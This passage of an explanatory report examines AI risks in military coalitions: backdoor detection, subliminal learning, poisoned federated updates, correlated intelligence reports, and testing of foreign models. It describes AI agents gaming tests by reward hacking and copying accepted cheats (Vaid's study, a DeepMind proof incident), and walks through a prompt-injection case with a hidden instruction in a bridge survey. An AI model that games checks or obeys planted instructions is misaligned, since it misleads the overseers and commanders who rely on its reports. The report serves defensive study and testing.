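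The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure computer code. The largest models in the trial had 14 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading systems. The method would not work on A-1, which only labels vehicles and so can't output its training data.

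The scanner looks for fixed phrases, but a trigger can also be a meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranks groups of suspicious phrases. For one backdoored model, the top group resembled the trigger, but none of its phrases activated the backdoor. That would give an investigator a useful lead, but it is not enough for an automatic pass or fail. In A-1, a trigger based on meaning might be a season or a type of landscape, and B could easily mistake its effect for an ordinary weakness of the model.

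### When one model labels another's training data

B might refuse A's weights as a precaution and still let A's model influence its own. Labelling images by hand is slow, so B could ask A to run A-1 over B's images and then train a separate model on the labels. B's analysts could check the labels for mistakes, but research on what Cloud and colleagues named "subliminal learning" in 2025 suggests that this may not catch everything.

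*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment. The researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned another model, the student, on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes showed the same obsession with cats, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing about animals.

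The effect is strongest when the student and the teacher are versions of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the experiment thousands of times with small Pythia language models. They counted how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every student in a comparison group whose teacher had no such preference.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat the whole comparison group | Median rise in preference in those runs (percentage points) |
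|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a student from another model family, Qwen. So B would be fairly safe from this effect if its model were unrelated to A-1. But if both countries' contractors had started from the same company's base model, perhaps without knowing it, the two models would be closely related, and refusing the weights would protect B less than it seemed to.

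Inspecting the data more closely might not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often each number had appeared, so no single list contained anything for a reader to find. In the Pythia models, this preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect.

The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the standing instructions at the start of the conversation were the same as in training, but only to 12.9% without those instructions. Testers could therefore miss an inherited trait if their instructions differ from the ones the forces will use in service. The effect vanished when the same team retrained all of a model's weights rather than a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did get it with full retraining.

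These findings justify some caution about military image models, but not much more, because the experiments mostly concern harmless preferences in language models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) comes closest to images. It describes training a student on numbers from a teacher that loved cats, then using the student as the part of an image generator that reads the request. The generator then drew cats more often. A teacher that hated cats had much the same effect, so the student seems to pick up a subject more readily than an attitude towards it. This is very different from passing on an instruction to ignore certain vehicles. It would still be sensible for B to record which labels came from a model, which model it was, and which base model that came from, since this takes little effort.

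### A bad update in federated learning

If C will not share its images at all, the partners can use federated learning and exchange only model updates. The idea of doing this in a military coalition goes back to research that Verma and colleagues summarised in 2019. In their scenario, the United States, Britain and an imaginary country called Kish each train a model on their own data, and a server in the United States merges the results. Their main reasons for not pooling the data are that there may be too much of it to send and that it may reveal what a country's sensors can do.

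The usual method is federated averaging, which works in rounds. The server sends the current model to A, B and C. Each country trains it on its own images and returns an update, meaning the change that this training made to each weight. The server combines the updates into a weighted average, applies it to the model and starts the next round. For each weight, the calculation is:

u = (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + n₃u₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

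Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the updates from A, B and C, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of images they trained on. A country with half the images has half the influence on the result.

Suppose the three countries have equal numbers of images and an intruder has taken over C's training computer. For one of the model's weights, A sends an update of 1.0, B sends 1.2 and C sends 11.0. The average is 4.4, four times the 1.1 that A and B would have reached without C. If the intruder also claims that C has eight times as many images as either partner, the weighted average rises to about 9.0. The server cannot check that claim because the images never leave C.

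One defence is to use the median, the middle value when the updates are sorted. Here the median is 1.2, and as long as A and B are honest, it will stay between their two updates whatever C sends. An intruder could still nudge each weight within that range each round, but could no longer move it far.

However, C's 11.0 might be legitimate. Barclay and colleagues point out that coalition partners commonly operate in different areas, so their training data differ for good reasons. If A and B have photographed only desert and C has photographed snow, training on C's images may produce large changes to the model that training on A's or B's would not. Taking the median discards those changes in every round, so the model remains bad at finding vehicles in snow, even though C was included mainly to improve this.

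The median also works only if most partners are honest. If intruders control both B and C and send 10.8 and 11.0, the median is 10.8, and the server discards the value from A, the only honest partner. With three countries, this defence can therefore withstand only one compromised partner. A single break-in at a contractor could defeat it if B and C both use that contractor's training software.

A compromise is to cap the size of any update. With a limit of 2.0, C's 11.0 counts as 2.0 and the average is 1.4. The model then learns slowly from C, whether C's update is honest or poisoned.

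Somebody has to decide whether snow or sabotage explains C's unusual update, but the people involved see different parts of the evidence. C's own staff can examine the images and the training computer. The server's operator sees the 11.0 but can't tell what caused it. The other partners may see only the merged model. Some coalitions might hide even more, because an update can reveal something about the images behind it. Cryptographic methods let a server add up the updates without seeing any single one, but they would also stop it from taking a median in the ordinary way or detecting that C's update was unusual.

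Verma and colleagues propose two remedies for honest differences between partners. The partners can exchange a few samples, so that A and B can see some of C's snow data and judge the update themselves. Alternatively, the server can keep several models, using C's model for conditions that only C has observed and a merged model for conditions that all three have observed. An attack on C would then do less damage elsewhere, although nobody could check C's model in snow.

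Their evidence for this is slight. They illustrate both remedies with an example that involves no attacker, using measurements of an electronic component at three sites under different conditions. Simple averaging gave a poor result, while both remedies came reasonably close to the truth. They also warn that choosing between models works only if the server can tell clearly which conditions each partner's data covers. That is easier with a table of measurements than with raw images, so exchanging samples looks more practical for the coalition's vehicle model, although C would have to share a few of the images it wanted to keep at home.

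*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four threats to language models that allies train through federated learning. A partner could question the shared model until it revealed another country's secrets, such as missile locations. A partner could also benefit from the model while withholding its own data, introduce subtle errors into the model's reasoning about a conflict, or feed it false information that then spreads to everyone. The paper calls all of these prompt injection, a term that normally refers to instructions hidden in what a model reads. Some of these scenarios involve altering the training data or the weights, which is poisoning.

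The paper argues for these scenarios but does not measure how often such attacks would work or how much damage they would do. It gives no measurements for its proposed remedies either, which include mock battles between attacking and defending language models, with military experts reviewing the results. The leak of secrets is the most plausible of the four scenarios, since Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered memorised training text from real models. This risk applies less directly to a model that only labels vehicles.

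Free riding could happen with any kind of model and would be hard to prove. If C did no training and returned an update of 0, the average in the earlier example would fall from 1.1 to 0.73. The server's operator would see much the same result from an honest partner whose images added nothing new to the model.

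## Tracing how false reports and instructions spread in use

Countries that never exchange data or model weights can still mislead each other, because they exchange reports, documents and, increasingly, the work of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and other systems). A partner might send a new model a few times a year, but reports arrive all day, and a commander may act on a false one before anyone checks it.

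### Two models that contradict each other

In his May 2026 speech, Major General Lynch described two NATO members that have each trained a model on their own satellite images, with their own labelling conventions and priorities. Their reports to a NATO commander contradict each other. According to Breaking Defense, Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence. He doesn't think any country can solve this alone.

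A's and B's reports may conflict even when their models pick out the same object. If A's analysts label self-propelled guns as tanks and B's label them as artillery, the same vehicle will appear under two names. Different reporting thresholds can also cause a contradiction. A model that looks for vehicles normally gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and its owner sets the threshold above which it reports a vehicle. If both models give an object 0.7, but A's threshold is 0.5 and B's is 0.8, A will report a tank and B will report an empty road.

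Defense News reports Lynch's list of what a recipient needs to know about each AI-assisted product: the model, its training data, the documented assumptions, the confidence threshold and the context. This information could change a commander's decision. Suppose that one in ten of the places under observation has a tank, and that each model reports 90% of real tanks and raises a false alarm at 10% of empty places. If A reports a tank on a road and B reports none, the two reports cancel out, and the chance of a tank is still 10%. But if the road is covered in snow, and B has documented that its model misses half of all tanks in snow, B's report counts for less and the chance rises to about 36%. That might justify sending a drone for another look but not ordering an attack.

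Lynch also called for common metadata, common model documentation, and interfaces that don't need new engineering for every new partner. Some allies, including the United States, already process satellite images with AI, while others are still considering basic questions about its use. Countries may resist some of these measures, because fully describing their training images could reveal what their satellites can see.

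### Three reports that agree

A single NATO model, which Lynch has also proposed, would remove many of these contradictions, but agreement between reports would then mean very little. False agreement is more dangerous than contradiction because it gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Suppose a headquarters watches 1,000 road junctions and 100 of them have a target, so the chance of a target at any one junction is 10% before any report arrives. As before, each model reports 90% of real targets and raises a false alarm at 10% of empty junctions.

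| Reports of a target at the same junction | Junctions with a target | Empty junctions | Chance that the target is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Three, independent | 72.9 | 0.9 | 99% |
| Three, all repeating one model's errors | 90 | 90 | 50% |

One report is weaker evidence than it seems, because empty junctions are so common that there are as many false alarms as real finds. A second independent report helps a great deal, since it repeats only a tenth of the false alarms. The odds that a junction is not empty start at 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by nine, giving 1 to 1 after the first report, 9 to 1 after the second and 81 to 1 after the third.

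In the invented coalition, however, B and C use a model derived from A's. If that model makes exactly the same errors as A's, the second and third reports add no evidence. A commander who believed the 99% figure would make about fifty mistakes in every hundred attacks while expecting about one.

Because B's fine-tuning has changed the model, the two models' reports will usually be neither fully independent nor identical. Testers can measure how much they overlap by running both models on the same labelled pictures. If the models were independent, both would raise a false alarm on about 1% of the empty pictures. Suppose tests show that both do so on 8%, and that both find 88% of the real targets. Two reports would then give a 55% chance that the target is real, only slightly better than one report.

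Different models can also make the same mistake if they receive the same image. Three countries might buy one commercial image of an inflatable tank, and each country's model might report a real tank. People can create false agreement too, through what intelligence staffs call circular reporting. An analyst in C reads A's report in the combined picture, summarizes it and sends the summary to headquarters, where it looks like a new source.

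### Recording what reports have in common

A headquarters can guard against this by recording the ancestry of each report. For the invented coalition, three reports of the same column of tanks might have these entries:

| Report (invented) | Picture | Model | Derived from | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | A's satellite, 06:10 | A-1 | No earlier model | None |
| From B | Commercial satellite, 06:40 | B-1 | A-1 | Analyst looked at the picture |
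| From C | Same commercial picture, 06:40 | B-1 | A-1 | None |

Software could then show the duty officer that the three reports are based on one family of models and two pictures. The officer should treat the family as a single source until tests have measured how often its models make the same mistake. The check by B's analyst is stronger evidence than C's whole report, although an analyst who sees the model's answer first may be inclined to agree with it.

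A country could do all this without handing over its weights, by sending only the hashes of its model and of every earlier model in the line. The earlier hashes are essential because fine-tuning changes the hash, so A-1 and B-1 would otherwise look unrelated. If a contractor won't disclose its base model, the entry should be "unknown", and headquarters should not count that report as independent.

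Language models need the same record. Slides published by NATO (2026) list two openly available models, Mistral Small and Meta's Llama, as deployed in software for its operational command. Any member's contractor can build on the same models. If a national assistant and a NATO assistant summarise a long intercepted conversation in the same way, they may both be making the same error because they share a model.

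The officer also has to see how uncertain each report is. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) describes a map for this purpose, developed with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry. The map shows the cameras and microphones that several partners have placed in a city. A circle around each event marks roughly where it happened, and a colour from yellow (weak) to red (strong) shows the system's confidence that something significant is happening. The user can open an event to see the evidence. In one example, a detected shooting, the software highlighted the gunman and not a passer-by, and showed that the video had influenced the result more than the sound.

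The project distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Cloud over a road causes the first kind, and an officer can wait for a clearer picture. If the model was trained on very few images of snow, another picture from the same satellite won't help much, and the officer needs an analyst or an unrelated model.

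Barrett-Powell and colleagues had demonstrated the map with recordings from live exercises but had not yet tested whether it helped people. The map can also mislead users when they switch the sensor symbols to the owners' flags, because three flags around one event look like three independent sources even if one family of models produced all the detections. A second switch that shows the model family behind each detection would correct that impression.

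### Instructions hidden in documents

Documents can contain text that misleads the software, as well as false reports that mislead readers. A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and any documents as one run of text, and it cannot dependably distinguish commands from the rest. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in a document so that the model treats it as an instruction. Unlike a backdoor, this does not require tampering with the model's weights. The attacker only needs to get the document into the files that the model searches.

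NATO's assistant AIDA answers questions from a collection of files, so it is the kind of system exposed to this risk. It is an example here because of that design, not because of any known breach. AIDA runs on the alliance's classified network, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An outsider would find it hard to plant a file there, but a partner may upload, in good faith, a document that someone else wrote.

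Suppose the joint headquarters of A, B and C uses a similar assistant, and C uploads an engineering company's survey of local bridges. An enemy agent at the company has added an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI system to describe the northern bridge as unsafe for tanks. An officer asks the assistant which bridges can carry tanks. The software finds the survey and passes the relevant page, including the hidden instruction, to the language model. The model may then answer that the northern bridge is unsafe and cite the survey.

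C's label on the file is correct and its digital signature is valid, because C signed the hidden line along with everything else. The citation is the officer's best protection, because anyone who opens the cited page will see that the bridge can carry 70 tonnes. But an officer in a hurry may trust the answer and copy it into a briefing. If the briefing is then added to the same collection, the next officer who asks will get two documents that agree.

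The danger is greater when an assistant can act as well as answer questions. NATO Allied Command Transformation planned for AIDA to draft documents, query data and connect to other NATO systems. It also described a future in which each staff officer has a team of agents to do research, write briefings and coordinate feedback. A hidden instruction could make such an agent copy a passage from A's restricted file into a briefing for C. Checking the user's permissions before each search would not prevent this if the user is allowed to read both files. The software would also have to check whether everyone who receives the briefing is allowed to read the material used in it.

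False information can also outlast the document that contained it. Another of the command's projects supports political-military decisions. It is meant to compare new information from command systems and open sources with a store of knowledge about NATO's priorities, and to add relevant items to the store. The software also stores its own inferences. If an item turned out to be false, deleting it would not delete the inferences based on it, so staff would need a record of which those were.

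A headquarters would be wise to combine several defences. Software can strip out invisible text and flag sentences addressed to a machine, although an attacker can word an instruction to look like ordinary prose. A person can approve every message before it leaves, but people who approve hundreds of harmless messages a day stop reading them carefully. The most dependable measure is to bar any agent that reads outside documents from opening secret files or sending messages. This works even if the agent obeys a hidden instruction, because it has no secrets to reveal and no way to send them out. The restriction also gives up much of the agent's benefit, since staff want an assistant that can combine everything they are allowed to read.

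### What participants built in Crossed Swords

NATO and its partners are already experimenting with AI agents that can act. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence organises Crossed Swords, an annual exercise in Tallinn that trains commanders and specialists to attack and defend computer networks. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) puts that year's attendance at about 240 people from 40 nations.

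Kovacs's *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026) reported that the 2026 exercise, held from 2 to 6 November, brought in AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak. Daybreak is a programme that gives vetted defenders access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) reports that participants used it to build, deploy and evaluate agents for cyber operations, and Zorz's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) adds that the exercise emphasised keeping humans in charge. Neither account gives results or says whether agents built by different countries exchanged work. Allied staff can evidently build such agents in a week, but it is harder to establish how the agents behave when they read each other's output.

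Allied institutions already use AI heavily outside the exercise. NATO's core institutions have access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through the alliance's communications agency. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts their use at up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a word or part of one). The EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry also have access.

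Besides making all these bodies dependent on one supplier, this arrangement could make their agreement about software misleading. Zorz reports a review of 27 software projects using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, in which the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That is a good record, but it doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. If five agencies examine a program with the same model and all find nothing, their results may be little more evidence than a single search.

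### Agents that copy each other

Agents that work together often keep a shared record so that each can build on the others' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, can spread through such a record. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked in. The study included six commercial models, but the first 14 experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

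Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its test file, so correct code was certain to fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code specially for the test, and told agents that could not complete the task to stop and explain why. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The main results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several experiments:

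| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A shared record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last row suggests that a good checker may not be enough. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats went on to cheat. Vaid's two explanations are that agents treat a mark of acceptance as permission and that the cheat itself shows them a method that passes. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

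Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone who saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see it.

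Models differed widely in how they responded to seeing one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A coalition should not choose a supplier on this result alone, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

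Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

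Warnings have to come before a cheat is marked as accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. A similar note in the record made almost no difference.

Whether an agent keeps cheating seems to depend largely on how much of its earlier conversation it can still see. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had already seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Restarting agents with a clean conversation may therefore be a sensible first step after an incident.

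Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were writing mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. The platform added every accepted proof to a common library, where other agents looked for good technique and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

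Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up bad behaviour from a message board, but cautions that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid largely avoids this problem by controlling what each agent saw, so differences in cheating can't simply reflect which agents went looking.

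Vaid did not test agents owned by different countries. The agents in a team had the same instructions about cheating and described each other as teammates. In the coalition, A's and B's agents might run on different models, under different national rules, with orders to treat foreign work cautiously. Those differences could slow the copying of cheats. The finding that cheating can spread through text alone still applies, so A would not protect its agents by keeping its model weights in its own country. A foreign label may also make little difference, because agents working alone copied a cheat about as often when it had no named source as when it came from an accepted teammate.

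In the invented coalition, the headquarters might require two sources before it marks a report as confirmed, and use software to count them. A's agent has only one picture, so it lists the picture twice, once under the satellite's name and once under the company's. The software marks the report as confirmed. B's and C's agents read the shared record to learn how to get their own reports confirmed, and they copy A's method. Soon the headquarters has many confirmed reports with only one source each.

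Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. In this example, the software could compare the pictures instead of counting names. The partners would also have to agree whether B's staff may cancel an acceptance that A's agent has received. B's staff should be able to do this quickly, but a cancellation notice alone would leave the method visible in the agents' record. Removing the entry from that record and keeping a copy for investigators would probably work better, although Vaid leaves that to future research.

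## Testing a model that another country built

Suppose country A sends country B the weights of model A-1 with a report showing that the model did well in A's tests. B still has to test the model, because A tested it for A's purposes, probably on pictures of the places A watches, and B's forces will use it somewhere else. After fine-tuning A-1 into B-1, B will have to test again, because B-1 is a different model and A's results may no longer apply to it.

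A sensible order is for testers to state how the model will be used, obtain its documentation, choose the test conditions, test its ordinary performance, test it under attack, test the whole system with its operators, and record exactly which version they tested. They often have to go back a step, usually because a bad result shows that they described the use too loosely.

### Stating the use and choosing the conditions

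The description "recognises vehicles in satellite images" is too vague to test. B might instead write that the model marks possible tanks in daylight pictures from two named satellites, that the area is mostly desert with snow-covered mountains in C's sector, and that an analyst checks every mark before a report goes to headquarters. Testers then know which pictures to collect and how much each kind of mistake matters. A false alarm takes the analyst a minute or two to check. A missed tank is worse, because nobody looks at the pictures the model left unmarked. If a commander later wants to send the marks straight to the artillery, a false alarm could kill people, so B would have to test the model separately for that use.

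Besides the written information that British rules already require, B should ask for the reporting threshold, details of how A's software resizes each picture before the model processes it, and the hashes of the training pictures. A and B may buy pictures from the same satellite company, so B's test could include pictures that A used in training. The model may get those right from memory, which would make its score too high. Comparing hashes finds exact copies without A having to reveal any pictures, but it won't find cropped copies.

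Test conditions are harder to choose because there are so many. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, four types of vehicle and two satellites make 72 combinations, without counting camouflage or the time of day. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the European Defence Agency, the EU body that coordinates military cooperation, advises developers to divide this "infinite test space" into scenarios. It also advises them to explain why they chose each critical and borderline scenario, and to analyse the risk from those they left out.

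The agency also describes a way to reduce the number of conditions to test. An expert suggests why a condition might cause trouble, for instance because a low winter sun casts long shadows that hide a tank's outline. The testers then collect data to check this explanation. If it holds, they can test the model on long shadows directly instead of covering every mountain valley in every winter month.

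A maker that chooses the test conditions will tend to pick ones that suit its product, often without meaning to. Major Modris Kairišs heads the Latvian centre that runs a NATO test range for drones and counter-drone systems. According to the UK Defence Journal, he told reporters that tests there had exposed a significant gap between what European electronic warfare companies produce and what a modern battlefield requires. B should therefore choose most of the conditions itself, and C should choose the ones for its own sector.

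### How many trials are enough

Suppose B has made model B-1 and most wants to avoid reporting civilian buses as tanks. It collects 299 pictures of buses, each from a different place and day, and B-1 makes no such mistake. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have turned up. If the rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

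(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the model makes no mistakes in 299 trials, the upper limit on its error rate is just under 1%, at 95% confidence. A model that misidentified one bus in a hundred would get through that many trials without a mistake slightly less than 5% of the time, so B can rule out a rate that high. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

B now sends B-1 and this result to C. C's forces will use the model only in the mountains, and only 30 of B's pictures show snow.

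| Pictures of buses (invented) | Trials | Mistakes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |
| Desert | 269 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Snow | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |

Unless C has good reason to think that snow makes no difference, the bound for its forces is 9.5%. At that rate, the model would mistake 95 of every 1,000 buses for tanks. A bad model could also pass such a small test. One that mistook one in twenty buses in snow for tanks would pass 30 trials about 21% of the time. To get its own bound under 1%, C needs 299 pictures of buses in snow. Even a country that can't build models could probably find an analyst to collect and label them, so this may be the most useful test C can do.

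The formula works only if the trials are independent. If B's 299 pictures showed just 30 buses, photographed about ten times each, and the model tended to get either all the pictures of a given bus right or all of them wrong, B would have learned little more than it could from 30 trials. This happens easily on a test range, where the same few vehicles drive past the same hill all week.

If B-1 makes one mistake in 299 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. B would need 473 trials with only one mistake to bring it back under 1%. B should fix the number of trials beforehand, because a tester who keeps going until the figure looks good will usually get a good figure. If B retrains the model on the picture that the model got wrong, B needs new pictures for the next test.

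B expects the model to miss some tanks, so instead of testing for zero failures, it estimates the share of tanks the model finds and states a margin of error. If the model finds 450 of 500 tanks in desert pictures, it has found 90%, and the true figure probably lies between 87% and 92%. If it finds 27 of 30 tanks in snow, it has also found 90%, but the true figure probably lies between about 74% and 98%. If the report gave only "90% in both conditions", C would not know that the snow figure is much less certain.

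A model's recall is the share of tanks it finds. Its precision is the share of its tank reports that are right, and this depends on how common tanks are in the test. In the earlier example of road junctions, one junction in ten had a target and each model's precision was 50%. If half the junctions had a target, it would be 90%. Tanks are often far more common in test sets than in a real landscape, because testers don't want to label thousands of empty fields, so B should recalculate precision for the conditions it expects.

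Metamorphic testing takes little effort and needs no labels. The European Defence Agency recommends it when developers build a model into a larger system. Testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, if C turns a picture upside down, the model should find the same number of tanks. If the number changes, something is wrong, even if C doesn't know how many tanks are there. Matching numbers don't prove that the model is right, because it can miss the same tank both ways up.

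### Testing for deliberate attacks

These calculations assume that the test pictures are a fair sample of what the model will meet in service. An enemy who has planted a backdoor will try to make sure they are not. If the trigger is a marking that appears by chance in one picture per million, and B tests 10,000 random pictures, there is about a 1% chance that any of them contains it. B would need to test about three million pictures to have a 95% chance of including the marking.

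Even then, B might not notice. If all 10,000 pictures show tanks and the model misses 10% of them, one more miss would not stand out among about 1,000. Once the fighting starts, the enemy can paint the marking on all its tanks, and a one-in-a-million failure becomes routine. Random testing therefore provides very little evidence about deliberate tampering, however many pictures B uses.

Testers have to search for such weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. They can run the backdoor detectors described earlier, and they can try tricks that an enemy might use against a sound model, such as parking inflatable tanks in a field or covering real ones with patterned nets. A pattern that fools the model in a digital image may not work when printed on a tarpaulin and photographed by a satellite, so testers need to try the most promising patterns outdoors. For an assistant based on a language model,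 they can hide instructions in documents and check whether the assistant follows them. For agents that share a record, they can plant an example of cheating in it and count how many agents copy it.

Red-teaming doesn't yield a failure rate. If three testers spend two weeks on a model and find no attack that works, B has learned only that three people with those skills and tools could not break it in two weeks. The test report should record who the attackers were, what access and equipment they had, how long they spent and which methods they tried, because a statement that the model passed adversarial testing is close to useless without these details.

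NATO researchers have tried to pool this work. Staff from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, led a NATO exploratory team on securing AI systems used by coalitions, according to Trifiletti in *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*. Such teams last a year and need at least two member countries to start. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed this team and a companion team on adopting AI faster. NATO planned to use their findings in its 2023 strategy update.

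The security team built on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI. It aimed to share protected intelligence on threats and weaknesses, improve defences, and develop red-teaming skills and exercises. If interest lasted, it could become a more formal three-year research group. The team was planned for research, not as a testing service, so B could not have sent it A-1 for testing. A common catalogue is still useful, because if A and B both describe their attacks in its terms, B can tell which ones A has already tried.

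### Testing with the operators and recording the version

A model that does well when tested alone can do badly once it is connected to a headquarters' other systems. The software that delivers the pictures might compress them more than A's did, or the map might place each mark 200 metres from the vehicle. The European Defence Agency warns that developers too often build and test models in isolation from the larger systems they will join. It suggests checking the data separately at several points as it moves through the system, since a good score from the model doesn't show that the input data was sound.

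The system also includes the people who use the model, so B could give two groups of analysts the same pictures, one with the model's marks and one without, and count the tanks each group finds. Some of the marks should be wrong, so that B can measure how often analysts accept them. If the group with the model finds fewer tanks because its members stop searching unmarked ground, B may do better to use the model only to check pictures that analysts have already searched. The agency also notes that explanations of a model's output that satisfy AI specialists often don't suit military users, so the explanations need testing on those users.

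Before relying on the model, B can run it in shadow mode, where it works on live pictures alongside the existing system but nobody acts on its output. After a month, B can compare the model's marks with what the analysts found. This test is safe and uses realistic pictures, but it can't show how analysts behave once they depend on the model.

All these results apply only to the version tested, and a hash of the weights is not enough to identify that version. If somebody raises the reporting threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the model will report fewer tanks but the hash will stay the same. B should record the weights, the threshold, the software that prepares the pictures, the instructions given to any language model, and the set of test pictures. Anyone who gets a strange result in service can then check whether the tested version produced it.

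### What testers can do with weights, queries or a report

With the full weights, B can do everything described so far without showing A its pictures. The weights also make attack tests much stronger, because a tester can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's score for "tank" and use this to work out a damaging pattern instead of guessing one. If B guards its copy of the model, nobody can change it without B's knowledge. B still lacks the training data, which would give it the best way to find out why a model fails.

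Suppose A keeps the weights and lets B send pictures to a server in A. B can still measure ordinary performance, and if the answers include confidence scores, it can check whether the model is right nine times out of ten when it gives a score of 0.9. It can attack the model by trying many variations of a picture and keeping those that lower the score. It could also train an imitation on the model's answers, work out attacks on the imitation and try them on the original, since attacks often carry over from one model to another. But it can't examine the weights for signs of a backdoor, and if A limits the number of queries, the attack tests won't be thorough.

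Query access has two further drawbacks. A receives every picture that B sends, and can learn from them which places and vehicles B is worried about. To avoid this, B may send only commercial pictures, but then it gets no results for the secret ones that matter most. A could also replace the model between the test and the operation. B can send the same set of pictures at intervals and compare the answers, which would probably reveal a large change to the model. It might not reveal an added backdoor, because the answers to ordinary pictures would hardly change.

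If B has only a written report, it can't test the model, but it can check whether A's stated use resembles its own, count the trials in each condition and calculate the bounds itself. It can also ask for the result on each picture instead of the averages. A report that doesn't give the number of trials in snow should count as no evidence of how the model performs in snow.

B could also ask to send observers, who would bring pictures that A has never seen and watch A's staff run the model on them. A could keep the weights, and B would get some results that A could not have prepared for. Of B's possible requests, this one probably gains the most evidence for the least disclosure. The observers would still have to trust that the model being tested is the one their forces will get. If A plans to deliver the weights later, B can ask for their hash at the test and check it on delivery.

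### The European Defence Agency's ten levels

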